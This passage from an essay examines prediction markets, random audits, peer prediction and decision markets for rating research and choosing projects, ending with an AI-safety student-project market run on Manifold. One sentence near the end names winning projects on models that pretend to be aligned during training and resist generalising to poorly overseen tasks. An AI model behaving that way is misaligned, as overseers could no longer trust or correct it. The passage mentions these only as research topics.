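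Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, tried to get similar information from a small market. They invited PhD students and researchers at every UK chemistry department to bet on the scores of 33 departments, and 16 people took part. Each received 10,000 points, worth £30. The traders first gave their estimates in a survey, then traded for two weeks. The market closed less than three weeks before the results came out. A department's score was the average of its stars, between 0 and 4. The market divided this range into eight intervals, with a contract on each that paid 100 points if the score fell inside it. An automated trader quoted prices using the logarithmic rule.

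Forecasts that took less effort were available to compare with this, including one based on the departmental h-index, the largest number n such that a department has published n papers with at least n citations each. Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting results of the Research Excellence Framework using departmental h-Index*, calculated this index for four subjects and posted their predictions before the REF results appeared.

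| Forecast for chemistry | Correlation with REF scores | Correlation with REF ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey, plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Scores from the previous exercise, in 2008 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Departmental h-index | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The market ranked the departments well, but so did the other methods. It did not beat the 2008 scores, which suggests that the traders knew little about what had changed since then. The h-index comparison is rough because it covers only 29 departments and uses a score that gives extra weight to top-rated work.

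The h-index did worse in other subjects, with correlations of 0.58 in biology, 0.55 in physics and 0.59 in sociology. It was also nearly useless for predicting which departments would rise or fall in the rankings. Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2015) called their predictions "wildly inaccurate" in a follow-up paper. That seems harsh for chemistry, but they were asking whether the index could replace the REF, where a small difference in score can cost a university money.

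Half of the departments attracted four traders or fewer, and nobody traded on Heriot-Watt or Queen's Belfast. The market's forecast for both stayed at 2.75, the average implied by the opening prices, but they scored 3.01 and 2.93. The market's forecasting error was smaller than the survey's, but Munafo and colleagues attribute this partly to the opening prices, which happened to be close to the weaker departments' scores. More trading on a department did not make its forecast more accurate.

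The market's largest miss was Liverpool, which came second with 3.50 after the market had put it in the middle of the field at 2.85. Tactics may explain some of the surprises. Universities could choose which staff to submit, and departments that submitted a smaller share of their eligible staff tended to do better than the survey had predicted. Anyone forecasting a REF score therefore has to predict how well a department uses the submission rules as well as how good its research is.

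### Betting on single papers

Before a REF, many departments hold a mock exercise to decide which papers to submit. For *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality*, Thompson, Dreber and colleagues (2022) ran six markets on 170 papers and other outputs being considered for submission, in four fields at three universities. Each market had between 4 and 31 traders, who were academics from the department concerned. They bet points for prize money on whether a paper would reach a given grade, such as 3*. The researchers had no access to REF grades for individual papers, so the markets paid out on the mock panels' grades.

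The markets matched the panels' verdicts more than 70% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if 70% of the papers reached the required grade, someone who always bet "yes" would be right just as often. The correlation of 0.48 between the two sets of ratings is better evidence that the traders could tell papers apart. Unlike in the chemistry experiment, markets with more traders and more trades tended to agree more closely with the panels, but there were only six markets, and they differed in other ways too.

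For one market, the researchers also trained machine-learning models on data such as citations, social media attention, authors and affiliations. The models were about as accurate as the market, and their ratings correlated strongly with its prices. Traders said they had used citations and journal prestige, along with their own sense of whether the research mattered. Models trained without the papers' text could therefore predict about as well as the traders, either because the traders relied on similar indirect signs of quality or because the panels did.

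According to *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?*, the project's summary of its results, a typical trader spent an hour and 50 minutes on the market, which worked out to about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. Some university representatives thought this was too much for departments with hundreds of papers to assess. The project suggested having a model sort all the papers first, running a market on those it placed in the middle, and asking a panel to read only those on which the model and the market disagreed.

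### Forecasting the judges

Both markets rewarded traders for predicting what a panel would say. Suppose a trader finds a flaw in a paper and thinks there is a 20% chance that its main claim is true. She expects the panel to miss the flaw and thinks there is an 80% chance of a high grade. If a contract on a high grade costs 60 cents, she should buy it, which raises the contract's price even though she thinks the paper's main claim is probably false.

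The experiment with Smith's and Inoua's names suggests how much this could matter. A perfectly accurate market on a reviewer's recommendation would have priced rejection of the same text at 65 cents under Inoua's name and 23 cents under Smith's.

The mock REF project acknowledged the problem in its question-and-answer page, *Prediction Markets*, which says that its markets, if they worked perfectly, would "preserve whatever bias already exists" in the REF. One suspected bias is towards prestigious journals. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) develops a statistical measure of how far REF scores seem to depend on where papers appeared rather than on how good they were. If panels do reward journal prestige, traders will make money by betting that papers in prestigious journals will score higher.

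A market can still reduce noise. Its prices forecast the verdict of a typical panel, so ranking papers by price could be more consistent than ranking them by one panel's scores. Noise also makes a market look less accurate than it is. The scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 correlated at 0.55. With that much noise, even a perfect forecast of the average panel's scores would have a correlation of only about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) with a single panel's scores. The correlation of 0.48 in the mock REF is more impressive compared with that maximum, assuming its panels were about as noisy. But prices would still reflect any error that every panel would make.

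A market that is supposed to correct the experts therefore needs some other way to settle its bets.

### Historians as judges

Hanson proposes settling markets on research quality with "prestige futures", in which people today would bet on how historians will rate a scholar or a paper in a century or two. The historians would evaluate perhaps 1% of the scholars and papers, chosen at random, and only bets on those would count.

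Compound interest makes it affordable to have historians evaluate works a century later. In Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, authors who feel neglected pay $20 for each work they enter. Half subsidises a market on the work, and the other half is invested to pay the historians. At 3% a year above inflation, that $10 grows to about $190 in a century. Only one work in a hundred needs an evaluation, so the historians could spend about $19,000 on each one they evaluate.

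Historians might be tempted to give top marks to everyone who had paid them, so Hanson would give them a fixed total of attention to distribute. Giving one paper more would mean giving another less. They would start from the attention each work actually received, measured by things like publication and citations, and reallocate it to bring the world to valuable truths sooner.

The strength of this method is that historians in 2126 will know which ideas worked and won't need jobs or grants from anyone now alive. Critics of continental drift, for example, would have lost their bets. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also hopes the prices would embarrass committees into changing their habits. If a committee thought it knew better than the market who deserved a post, people could ask why its members weren't betting on their judgment.

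Historians could still inherit today's mistakes. A reader of Hanson's blog asked whether a loyalist who opposed American independence in the late 1700s would get a fairer hearing now, when the winning side has had two centuries to gain status. One reply was that some biases last but others fade, so a neglected author still has a better chance with later readers than with contemporaries. That argument is plausible for a claim like Wegener's, which new evidence eventually vindicated. It is less convincing for a research programme that everyone dropped because eminent people dismissed it, since historians may have no evidence of what it would have achieved.

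Someone also has to choose the historians. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects some "politics and corruption" over who qualifies to judge a later consensus, because good judges need to know the field. Today's reputations would influence these judges less than they would a panel of today's professors, but the reputations of a later generation would still affect the result.

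Hanson suggests a test that could begin now. Several independent teams of historians would rank works from a century or two ago, and the organisers would check how well the rankings agreed. If the teams agreed no better than the NeurIPS committees did, the outcome of a bet on one team's ranking would depend partly on chance.

Even if the teams agreed, a funder would not learn whether the market was accurate until long after spending the money. Locking up money for that long would be costly for traders, and today's traders would never see their bets settle. They could profit only by selling to later traders, so they would have to predict opinion over the next few years, when current reputations still matter.

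### Random audits

A funder who needs an answer sooner can ask trusted judges to examine a random sample. Munafo and colleagues suggest this for the REF, with panels fully assessing some departments and the market used to extrapolate to the rest.

Suppose a funder has 200 papers and can pay for thorough assessments of only 20. It opens a market on each paper, with a contract that pays $1 if judges rate the paper worth extending. When trading closes, the funder draws 20 papers at random and sends them to the judges. Contracts on those papers pay out according to the verdicts, and traders in the other 180 markets get their money back. The funder can then use all 200 prices. If each assessment takes ten hours, the judges work for 200 hours instead of the 2,000 needed to assess every paper.

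The draw has to include papers with low prices. If the judges looked only at papers with high prices, nobody could profit from spotting a good paper that was priced too low.

The problem is that traders earn very little. In the earlier logarithmic rule example (b = 100, opening price 50 cents), a trader who believed "yes" had an 80% chance could expect to gain $19.30. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, her expected gain falls to $1.93. If reading the paper takes her two hours, she earns less than a dollar an hour.

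The funder can fix this by raising b, because refunded markets cost it nothing. With b = 100, it could lose up to $13,860 if all 200 markets paid out, but only $1,386 if 20 did. If only 20 pay out, it can raise b to 1,000 and still lose no more than $13,860. The trader would then gain $193 on average if the judges examine her paper, or $19.30 after accounting for the 10% chance that they do.

But she now has to put up $916, and nine times out of ten she will get it back without any profit. To bet on 20 such papers, she would need $18,320. The funder could let her deposit a tenth of that, $1,832, because only about two of her 20 bets will count. But if the judges examined four of her papers and rejected them all, she would lose $3,664, and someone would have to cover the $1,832 that her deposit didn't.

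Twenty audits are also too few to measure the market's accuracy well. If its forecasts were correct for 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 53% to 89%. Repeated rounds would narrow this interval and give traders a record to learn from.

One proposal would apply random audits to alignment grants. The judges would be Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, researchers known for strict views about which alignment work is useful. Traders would bet on whether the judges would approve each proposed project, and the grantmaker would fund the projects with the highest prices. The judges would then evaluate a random subset, and all other bets would be void. The aim is to apply the judges' standards to far more proposals than they could read.

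Critics doubted that a public market would add much to the forecasts of well-informed grantmakers. They also thought forecasters would need feedback more than once a year to improve, although forecasters could practise on finished research. The person who proposed the scheme expected applicants to start writing proposals that the judges would like and considered this an advantage, but it is one only if the judges are right about what the field needs.

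A random audit brings reputation back into the market more than any other way of settling a bet on quality. The funder picks judges for their standing, and although they review only 20 papers, traders price all 200 by predicting their judgments. Traders may do better by studying the judges' essays than by studying the research. The funder could reduce these problems by hiding authors' names and market prices from the judges. It could also draw the judges at random from a larger pool after trading closes, so that traders have to predict what informed people generally would think. Researchers who wrote the 180 unaudited papers might still object, as Munafo and colleagues expect universities would if their funding depended on a predicted score.

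Audits don't require a market, either. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, discuss a simpler scheme for students who mark one another's essays. A teaching assistant also marks a random sample. Students' rewards depend on agreement with the assistant on those essays and are fixed for the rest, so students gain nothing by guessing what their classmates will say. They report that a system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years. A funder could pay reviewers in the same way and average their answers.

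### Citations and adoption

A contract can also pay out on something anyone can count. For example, it might pay $1 if the paper on the hypothetical monitoring tool has at least 100 citations by October 2029. Such a contract is easy to settle and leaves little to argue about.

The case for citations is that they provide information nobody has when a paper first appears. In *How Should Peer-Review Panels Behave?*, Sgroi and Oswald (2012) treat them as evidence that gradually reveals a paper's importance. They suggest how REF panels could combine citations with information about where the paper was published, but do not recommend relying on such measures alone. For whole departments, it may not be necessary to wait for more citations. When Mryglod and colleagues recalculated the h-index for the 2008 exercise with several more years of citations, the rankings hardly changed and did not match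 the panels' scores noticeably better.

However, citations measure attention, and the earlier comparisons of citations with replication results give little reason to treat attention as a sign of quality. A market that forecast citations perfectly could still rank unreliable papers highly.

The measure may also get worse once money depends on it, since Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Before the 2014 REF, universities recruited academics with strong publication records and put large numbers of staff on the smallest part-time contract that qualified them for submission. Some hired science writers to prepare their case studies. Universities did this to impress expert panels, so expert judgement can be gamed too, but a simple count is easier to game. Mryglod and colleagues worry that chasing such scores would favour fashionable, incremental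 work over more basic research.

Researchers could also game public prices. A reader of Overcoming Bias predicted that they would learn which features raised a study's price, then drop data or adjust their analyses to imitate those features. Hanson answered that researchers already do this to get published, so his markets need only avoid making it worse. But if a contract settles on citations, the imitation might never be detected, because a dubious paper can be cited for years.

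Adoption is harder to fake, because putting a method into a product takes engineering time that a company is unlikely to spend as a favour to the authors. A contract could pay if at least two large AI developers report using the monitoring tool in their deployed systems by a certain date. But companies also choose tools because they are cheap and convenient, and excellent research showing that a profitable product is unsafe might never be adopted.

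With either proxy, the funder doesn't have to appoint a judge, but reputation still influences what people cite or use. A famous author's paper may attract more citations just because more people notice it. If only a handful of companies can adopt a method, their staff effectively act as the judges.

### Paying reviewers to predict one another

If there is neither an outcome nor a trusted judge, a funder can pay reviewers based on how their reports compare with other reviewers' reports. The simplest scheme, which pays for agreement, quickly fails.

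Suppose a paper has an eminent author, and every reviewer starts out 80% confident that it is sound. Each reads it and judges it correctly 70% of the time. Because of her initial confidence, a reviewer whose reading suggests that the paper is flawed should still put the chance that it is sound at 63%, and the chance that a colleague's reading will be favourable at 55%. If she earns money by agreeing with the colleague, she maximises her expected earnings by reporting "sound".

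Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a remedy, peer prediction, in 2005. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, it rewards a report according to how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. In the example, the organiser calculates that a reviewer with a favourable reading should expect a colleague to say "sound" 66% of the time, and one with an unfavourable reading 55% of the time. The organiser converts each reviewer's verdict into the matching probability and scores that probability against the colleague's verdict. If the payment is $100 × (1 − the squared error), a reviewer who found the paper flawed can expect $75.28 for saying so and $74.10 for saying "sound", so honesty earns only $1.18 more.

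This works if the reviewers share the same starting beliefs, the organiser knows those beliefs, and one reviewer's judgment of the paper is evidence about another's. Each reviewer also has to expect the others to be honest. If they all say "sound" without opening the paper, each earns $88.53, while honest reviewers who read it average $76.72.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the reviewers' starting beliefs. Reviewers give a verdict and predict how the others will answer. They earn a bonus if their verdict is more common than the group predicted. If reviewers expect 15% of the group to say "flawed" and 30% do, those who said "flawed" win the bonus even though they are in the minority. This rewards honesty because a reviewer who has found a flaw has some reason to think that others have found it too, so she should expect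 "flawed" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Prelec's version needs an unlimited number of participants to guarantee that honesty is rewarded, according to Gao and colleagues, but later variants work with as few as three.

Neither scheme removes the temptation to coordinate. Gao and colleagues point out that people usually share some information that takes little effort to get. For example, students marking essays can base their marks on length and spelling without reading the argument. The paper proves that when such information exists, a scheme that uses only the participants' reports, with no prior knowledge of how their readings are distributed, can't guarantee that everyone is paid the most when all report honestly.

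The author's name is a convenient signal of this kind for reviewers of research. Even though no judge was chosen for their reputation, the reviewers can earn the most by all trusting authors' reputations. They don't need to conspire, because each only has to suspect that the others haven't read the paper carefully. In some experiments on such schemes, participants reported honestly, but in one they settled on uninformative answers.

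Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of, random audits alone could secure honest reports with fewer trusted assessments than a mixture of audits and peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) argues for peer prediction on grounds of cost. Several ordinary reviewers may be much cheaper than one expert, so a funder may prefer peer prediction even if it gives weaker incentives. The paper proposes a scale for comparing peer prediction with audits, on which 0 is as good as paying people at random and 1 is as good as checking every task against the truth.

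### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction collects separate reports, which the funder still has to combine. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that both collects and combines forecasts. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used in place of the true outcome. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else gains or loses depending on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

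The same design works with ordinary contracts, except that a "yes" contract pays the final price instead of $1 or nothing. Suppose b = 100 and a trader moves the price from 50 to 70 cents. She gains $16.70 if the market closes at 80 cents and loses $8.70 if it closes at 50 cents.

Her report can influence the people who will determine her payment, so she might exaggerate to make them more certain. If they couldn't see her report, she would have a reason to shift it towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by ensuring that enough people trade after her. If each of them has independent information, together it will outweigh anything she could do to mislead them, and her best guess about the final forecast will be close to her honest belief. For reviewers who each have a favourable or unfavourable reading that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula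 requires six more reviewers after her, and it requires more if their opinions are more finely graded.

Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Traders who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because they never improve on the previous forecast. This is an advantage over paying for agreement, where people earn the most by all giving the same answer, even if they put in no effort.

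The conditions are demanding, however. Traders must be perfectly rational, be indifferent to risk, and share the same starting beliefs. Their information must also be independent given the truth, meaning that their errors are unrelated. Researchers from rival schools do not share starting beliefs, and close colleagues rarely have independent information.

Suppose a trader spends a week on a paper, finds a subtle flaw and concludes that the paper has only a 30% chance of being sound. The price is 50 cents, but she expects later traders to rely on the author's name instead of checking the paper, and to push the price up to 80 cents. If the market settles at 80 cents, she loses $34.10 by selling until the price is 30 cents, or gains $19.30 by buying until it is 80 cents. In a market that settled on a replication, selling would earn her $33.60 if the replication failed. She could publish her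 reasons, but her profit would then depend on persuading the later traders.

Srinivasan and colleagues present a theoretical result and call for experiments with real participants. They also mention a variant in which the organiser has trusted people trade last. Earlier traders then have good reason to be honest, because they know the final forecasts will be honest. For the paper with the subtle flaw, this would help only if the trusted traders found the flaw themselves or took the earlier sale seriously, so the funder would have to choose people likely to do one or the other.

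## Conditional markets for choosing research projects

The markets described so far produce forecasts, and the funder decides how to use them. In 1999 Hanson proposed basing the decision directly on market prices. His decision market has one conditional market for each option, and the decision maker picks the option with the best price. In a conditional market, bets stand only if a stated condition holds, and traders get their money back otherwise. The idea is also called futarchy, a term Hanson coined for a form of government run this way.

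### How the market picks a project

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects, A and B. It announces a test of success that suits either one, such as an independent team confirming the project's main result within two years, and says it will fund whichever project has the higher market price on a given day. Then it opens a market on each. If the funder picks A, a contract on A pays $1 if A succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the funder picks B, everyone who traded on A gets a refund.

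When trading closes, the funder compares the contract prices, funds the project with the higher price, and cancels all trades on the other project. Two years later, a judge decides whether the funded project succeeded, and the remaining contracts pay out.

Because of the refund, traders can ignore the chance that the funder will pick the other project. A trader who thinks A has a 70% chance of success if funded should buy at any price below 70 cents, as in an ordinary market. An even chance of a refund halves her expected profit but doesn't change the price at which she should stop buying, so her trades push the price towards her estimate of A's chance of success if funded.

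### The refund problem

Suppose A's price is 0.60, which is correct, and B's is 0.30, but B would succeed half the time. In an ordinary market with the logarithmic rule (b = 100), a trader who knew this could raise B's price to 0.50 and expect to gain $8.70. In a decision market she gains nothing, because the funder still picks A and cancels her trades.

This mistake doesn't harm the decision, because A is the better project. If one trader knew that B had a 70% chance, he could push its price above A's and make money. But the mistake can harm the decision when the evidence is split among several traders. Suppose two traders have separate and equally strong evidence in B's favour. Either piece alone would justify a price of 0.50, and both together would justify 0.70, making B the better project. Neither trader has a reason to move B's price unless she expects the other to follow.

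Refunds can also reward a trader for steering the funder towards the worse project. The trader who knows that B's chance is 50% could sell A until its price falls to 0.49, then buy B up to 0.50. The funder would pick B, giving up a 60% chance of success for a 50% chance, and cancel her trades on A. She could then expect to make the $8.70 after all. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes the same trick with a manager choosing between two software developers. The trick is risky unless the trader trades last. If someone else buys A back up to 0.60 before the close, her sales of A count, and she can expect to lose about $2.40 on them.

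Critics of a popular project have the worst incentives. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance, but an expert knows solar's chance is one third. If she corrects solar's price, the company picks wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and she profits from predicting that solar would do badly.

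She might not even need to lie about the rival. Suppose A's price is 0.60, but she finds a flaw that lowers its chance of success to 20%, and B's price of 0.30 is correct. If she sells A down to 0.20, A loses the grant and her trades are refunded. If she stops at 0.31, the funder still picks A, and she can expect to make about $30. Anyone else who learned of the flaw would face the same choice and would gain nothing by selling A down another two cents, to 0.29. The funder would therefore pay for a project with a 20% chance of success when one with a 30% chance was available.

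### The selection problem

A conditional price can mislead even when everybody trades honestly, because it estimates how often a project succeeds in the cases where the funder picks it, and those cases may be unusual.

Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success. Project B has an 80% chance if its lead researcher is strong and a 20% chance if she is weak. The two are equally likely, so B's overall chance is 50%. The traders don't know which she is, but they know that the funder plans to interview her and will pick B only if she impresses. Bets on B will stand only if she is strong, so a contract on B is worth 80 cents. If the funder sees this price, skips the interview and picks B, it will have chosen a project with a 50% chance of success over one with a 60% chance.

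*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how the blogger Dynomight called this confusion of cause with correlation a "fundamental flaw" in futarchy. Users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, then opened a market based on Dynomight's thought experiment about a coin.

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, met the same difficulty with grants. A donor's decision to fund a project is evidence that it will succeed, because the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. The company asked its tool for separate forecasts with and without the money for 18 AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026. For one journalism centre, the forecast chance of the chosen outcome was 78% with no grant from the donor and 81% with the full amount. For a campaign seeking parliamentarians' signatures, the chance was 39% without the grant and 70% with it. A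 market that priced only success after funding would have ranked the journalism centre higher, although the forecast gain from funding was about ten times as large for the campaign.

Those forecasts are hard to check because the outcomes differ from project to project, the deadline is the end of 2028, and each project will receive only one level of funding, so nobody will see its outcome at any other level. Still, they address the right question for a donor. A funder could also put that question to a decision market by adding a second market on each project that counts only if the funder rejects it.

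### Choosing partly by lot

Chen and Kash, with Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder, found a remedy for the refund problem. The funder gives every project some chance of selection and draws the winner at random. It then divides each trader's gains and losses on the winner by the winner's probability of being drawn.

Suppose the funder picks the project with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The trader who raises B from 0.30 to 0.50 now has a 10% chance that her trades will count, but if they do, she gains or loses ten times as much. Her expected gain is 0.1 × $87, or $8.70, the same as in an ordinary market. For any number of projects, if the funder picks project i with probability dᵢ and the trader's expected gain on it in an ordinary market is gᵢ, her total expected gain is

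sum of dᵢ × (gᵢ/dᵢ) = sum of gᵢ.

The probabilities cancel, so a trader can't profit by changing which project the funder is likely to pick. The critic who found the flaw in A should now keep selling it until its price falls to 0.20. The 2014 paper compares the funder to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and counting the less likely ones for more.

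Chen and colleagues also prove that every scheme needs the lottery. Suppose a project has no chance of selection, and two traders disagree only about that project. Bets on it will never settle, so any given forecast has the same expected payment for both traders. The forecast that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, so honesty can't be the single best policy for both.

The same weighting deals with the selection problem. Suppose the funder still interviews B's lead researcher, but picks B with a probability of 90% if she is strong and 10% if she is weak, and scales the payouts in inverse proportion to those probabilities. The strong and weak cases then count equally, so a contract is worth 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 50 cents, which matches the 50% chance the funder needs to know.

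The most obvious drawback is that the funder will sometimes pay for the worse project. If A's chance of success is 60% and B's is 50%, a lottery that funds B 10% of the time lowers the average chance from 60% to 59%. That drop is small, but the lottery will occasionally fund a project that everyone expected to fail.

The funder can make bad draws rarer, but then it has to hold more money in reserve. At b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, a 10% chance of selection raises its largest possible loss on a project from $69 to $693, and a 1% chance raises it to $6,931. The funder's expected payment to traders does not change, but the possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. With ten projects and a reserve of $5,000, each project would need at least about a 1.4% chance of selection, which leaves at most 87.5% for the favourite. A reserve below $693 could not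 cover the largest possible loss under any set of probabilities.

As with random audits, traders also have to put up more money. Raising B from 0.30 to 0.50 takes about $340 instead of $34 when B has a 10% chance of selection. The proof assumes that traders are indifferent to such risks, consider one trade at a time, and don't care which project wins. A trader who has to read a long proposal for a 1% chance of a large payment may well not bother.

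The last problem is credibility, because the funder must go through with an unlucky draw. Chen and colleagues write that for the manager in their example, hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". If traders think the funder will quietly draw again, they lose their reason to be honest. A funder that makes dozens of grants could keep such a promise more easily than one that makes a single grant, since it could publicly set aside a few for the lottery.

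*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes one remedy that avoids the lottery, which is to replace the refunded bets with a single market on combinations of decisions and outcomes. This market would also forecast which project the funder will pick, but traders would still profit from correctly estimating B's chance of success only if the funder picked B.

The 2014 paper suggests asking one expert to recommend a project and paying her a bonus if it succeeds. She then does best by recommending the project she thinks is most likely to succeed, and the funder can always follow her recommendation. This is cheap and rewards honest advice, but the funder has to choose the expert, learns nothing about the other projects and can't combine what several people know.

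### A decision market for replications

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), by Felix Holzmeister, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues, is the best test of a decision market on research. The market covered 41 social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, all run on the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In November 2021, 162 researchers with $50 each traded for two weeks on which findings would replicate. They knew that the team would try to replicate the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17.

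Each of those 17 therefore had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, and a correct share in one of the two selected studies paid 8.5 tokens instead of 1. A trader who thought one of the 17 had a 60% chance of replicating could value a share at 2/17 × 8.5 × 0.60, or 0.60 tokens, as in an ordinary market. The team gave no refunds, so she would lose her stake if the study was not selected, but she could never lose more than she had paid.

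| How the team selected the study | Studies | Average closing price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 0.87 | 10 (83%) |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 0.30 | 4 (33%) |
| Random draw | 2 | | 0 |
| All | 26 | | 14 (54%) |

The prices were informative, but the groups were small, so the 95% intervals for the replication rate are wide: 52% to 98% in the high-priced group and 10% to 65% in the low-priced one. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.505. Holzmeister and colleagues had expected about 0.67, partly because they were replicating the studies with the highest and lowest prices, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

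The poll that the same people answered beforehand had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes. Its Brier score was 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market. The original p-values alone had a correlation of −0.40 with the outcomes. Holzmeister and colleagues accept that a simple poll may be the more practical way to choose studies. They found no clear sign that forecasters were more accurate on studies where they rated their own expertise more highly.

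The experiment shows that a market with scaled payouts can forecast about as well as ordinary replication markets. It can't show that the lottery improved the prices, because there was no comparison market without one, and two randomly selected studies provide little evidence of how accurate the mid-range prices were. The selection problem could hardly arise, because the team followed a mechanical rule and choosing to test a finding doesn't make it more likely to replicate. The success of a new research project, however, depends on the people who carry it out and on what the funder knows about them.

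Lotteries also become harder to run as the number of applicants grows. If AISI had funded 57 of its 60 projects by price and drawn the other three from the remaining 44 on its shortlist, contracts on those three would have had to pay about 15 times the usual amount. If it had drawn them from all the unsuccessful applicants, the contracts would have had to pay nearly 250 times the usual amount. A funder using this method would therefore still need a panel, or something cheaper, to shorten the list first.

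### Nine student projects in alignment

In autumn 2025, Geodesic, a new AI safety startup, opened a decision market to help choose projects for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), a training programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. Geodesic was supplying some of the programme's mentors. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), it invited the public to bet on nine proposals, divided into three groups by mentor, and said it would run the project with the best forecast in each group. Geodesic believed that this was the first public use of futarchy to decide on concrete research projects. niplav had tried something similar on a smaller scale in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* (2024), opening markets on a set of self-experiments, then running two of them and scoring the forecasts.

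The markets were on Manifold, and traders bet on five outcomes for each project:

1. The team publishes a LessWrong post within six months, and it gains at least 50 upvotes within a month.
2. If there is a post, it gains at least 150 upvotes within a month.
3. The team uploads a paper to the preprint site arXiv within nine months.
4. If there is a paper, one of three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) accepts it within six months of the upload.
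5. If there is a paper, it receives at least 10 citations within a year of the upload.

Geodesic ranked the projects by the plain average of their five prices. A trader, Bolton Bailey, spotted a flaw in this method. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper it produces has a 50% chance of reaching a conference and a 50% chance of getting 10 citations. Another project has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but any paper is certain to achieve both. The three prices average 60% for the first project and 73% for the second, so the second ranks higher, although the first is twice as likely to end in a conference paper. Multiplying the conference and citation chances by the chance of a paper before averaging gives 53% for the first project and 20% for the second.

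Geodesic confirmed that the second project would win. It agreed that multiplying would probably make more sense, but wanted a total that people could work out at a glance. It also thought such cases were unlikely, because a small team can fairly easily produce a preprint in nine months. That is a reasonable answer to Bailey's extreme numbers, but a milder version of the problem could still matter. A team that writes up only striking results will have a higher rate of conference acceptance per paper than a team that writes up everything. Under the plain average, it benefits from leaving out its other results, so the selection problem also affects the measure of success.

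After about two weeks, JasonB, who had posted the announcement on LessWrong, named the three winning projects. The first was about whether models that only pretend to be aligned during training keep their original goals, the second about models' ability to monitor their own internal workings, and the third about models that resist extending what they learn to tasks that people can't oversee well. Manifold was to cancel the bets on the other six projects, so at most 15 of the 45 forecasts would be settled.

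The students were due to start on 1 December 2025, so the deadlines for a post and a paper fell in June and September 2026. Geodesic did not report in its posts how many people traded, and there appears to be no published account of how the outcomes due by then resolved. The conference results could take until March 2027 and the citation counts until September 2027. Even a full set of results would be weak evidence on whether the market chose well, because three projects are too few to test the prices and nobody will know what the six rejected projects would have achieved.

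### Could Geodesic do without a lottery?

A LessWrong reader asked whether Geodesic would randomise some of its choices, as Dynomight had suggested. Geodesic declined, saying the theoretical oddities of decision markets should not affect it because the options were all of a similar kind, the market itself made the decision, and the mentors were trading, as Hanson recommends.

This approach addresses most of the selection problem well. There would be no interview after trading closed, so the final choice could not depend on information missing from the prices. The mentors knew the proposals best and could add that knowledge to the prices by trading. Also, if the prices of similar projects are inflated by similar amounts, their ranking stays the same.

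It is not a complete answer, since some projects are more uncertain than others. Suppose the mentor of the earlier project B knows whether its chance is 80% or 20%. Other traders can safely buy B at 70 cents if they expect the mentor to trade before the close. If the chance is 80%, the contract is worth 80 cents. If it is 20%, the mentor will sell, B will not be chosen, and the traders will get refunds. But if the mentor never trades, B may be chosen at 70 cents when its average chance is only 50%.

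The refund problem remains in full. Manifold refunds a mentor's bets on a rejected project like anybody else's, so a mentor who knew that the third-placed project in a group deserved to be a close second could not profit by trading on that knowledge. A mentor who found a flaw in the favourite would have earned more by leaving it just ahead than by pushing it out of first place. People who trade for play money may correct prices anyway, out of interest or to help the organisers, but the market then depends on goodwill, as a poll does.

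Geodesic was also well placed to randomise. Scaled payouts in play money would have cost it little, though it might have needed a workaround to make them on Manifold. Its own mentors backed all nine proposals, so even an unlucky draw would have given the students a project that a mentor thought worth doing. Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism*, on Overcoming Bias, recommends starting with many similar decisions whose outcomes are soon known, so that people can learn which details work. Student projects are similar and numerous, and choosing a few at random would have shown how projects with low prices turn out.

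### Forum votes as a measure of success

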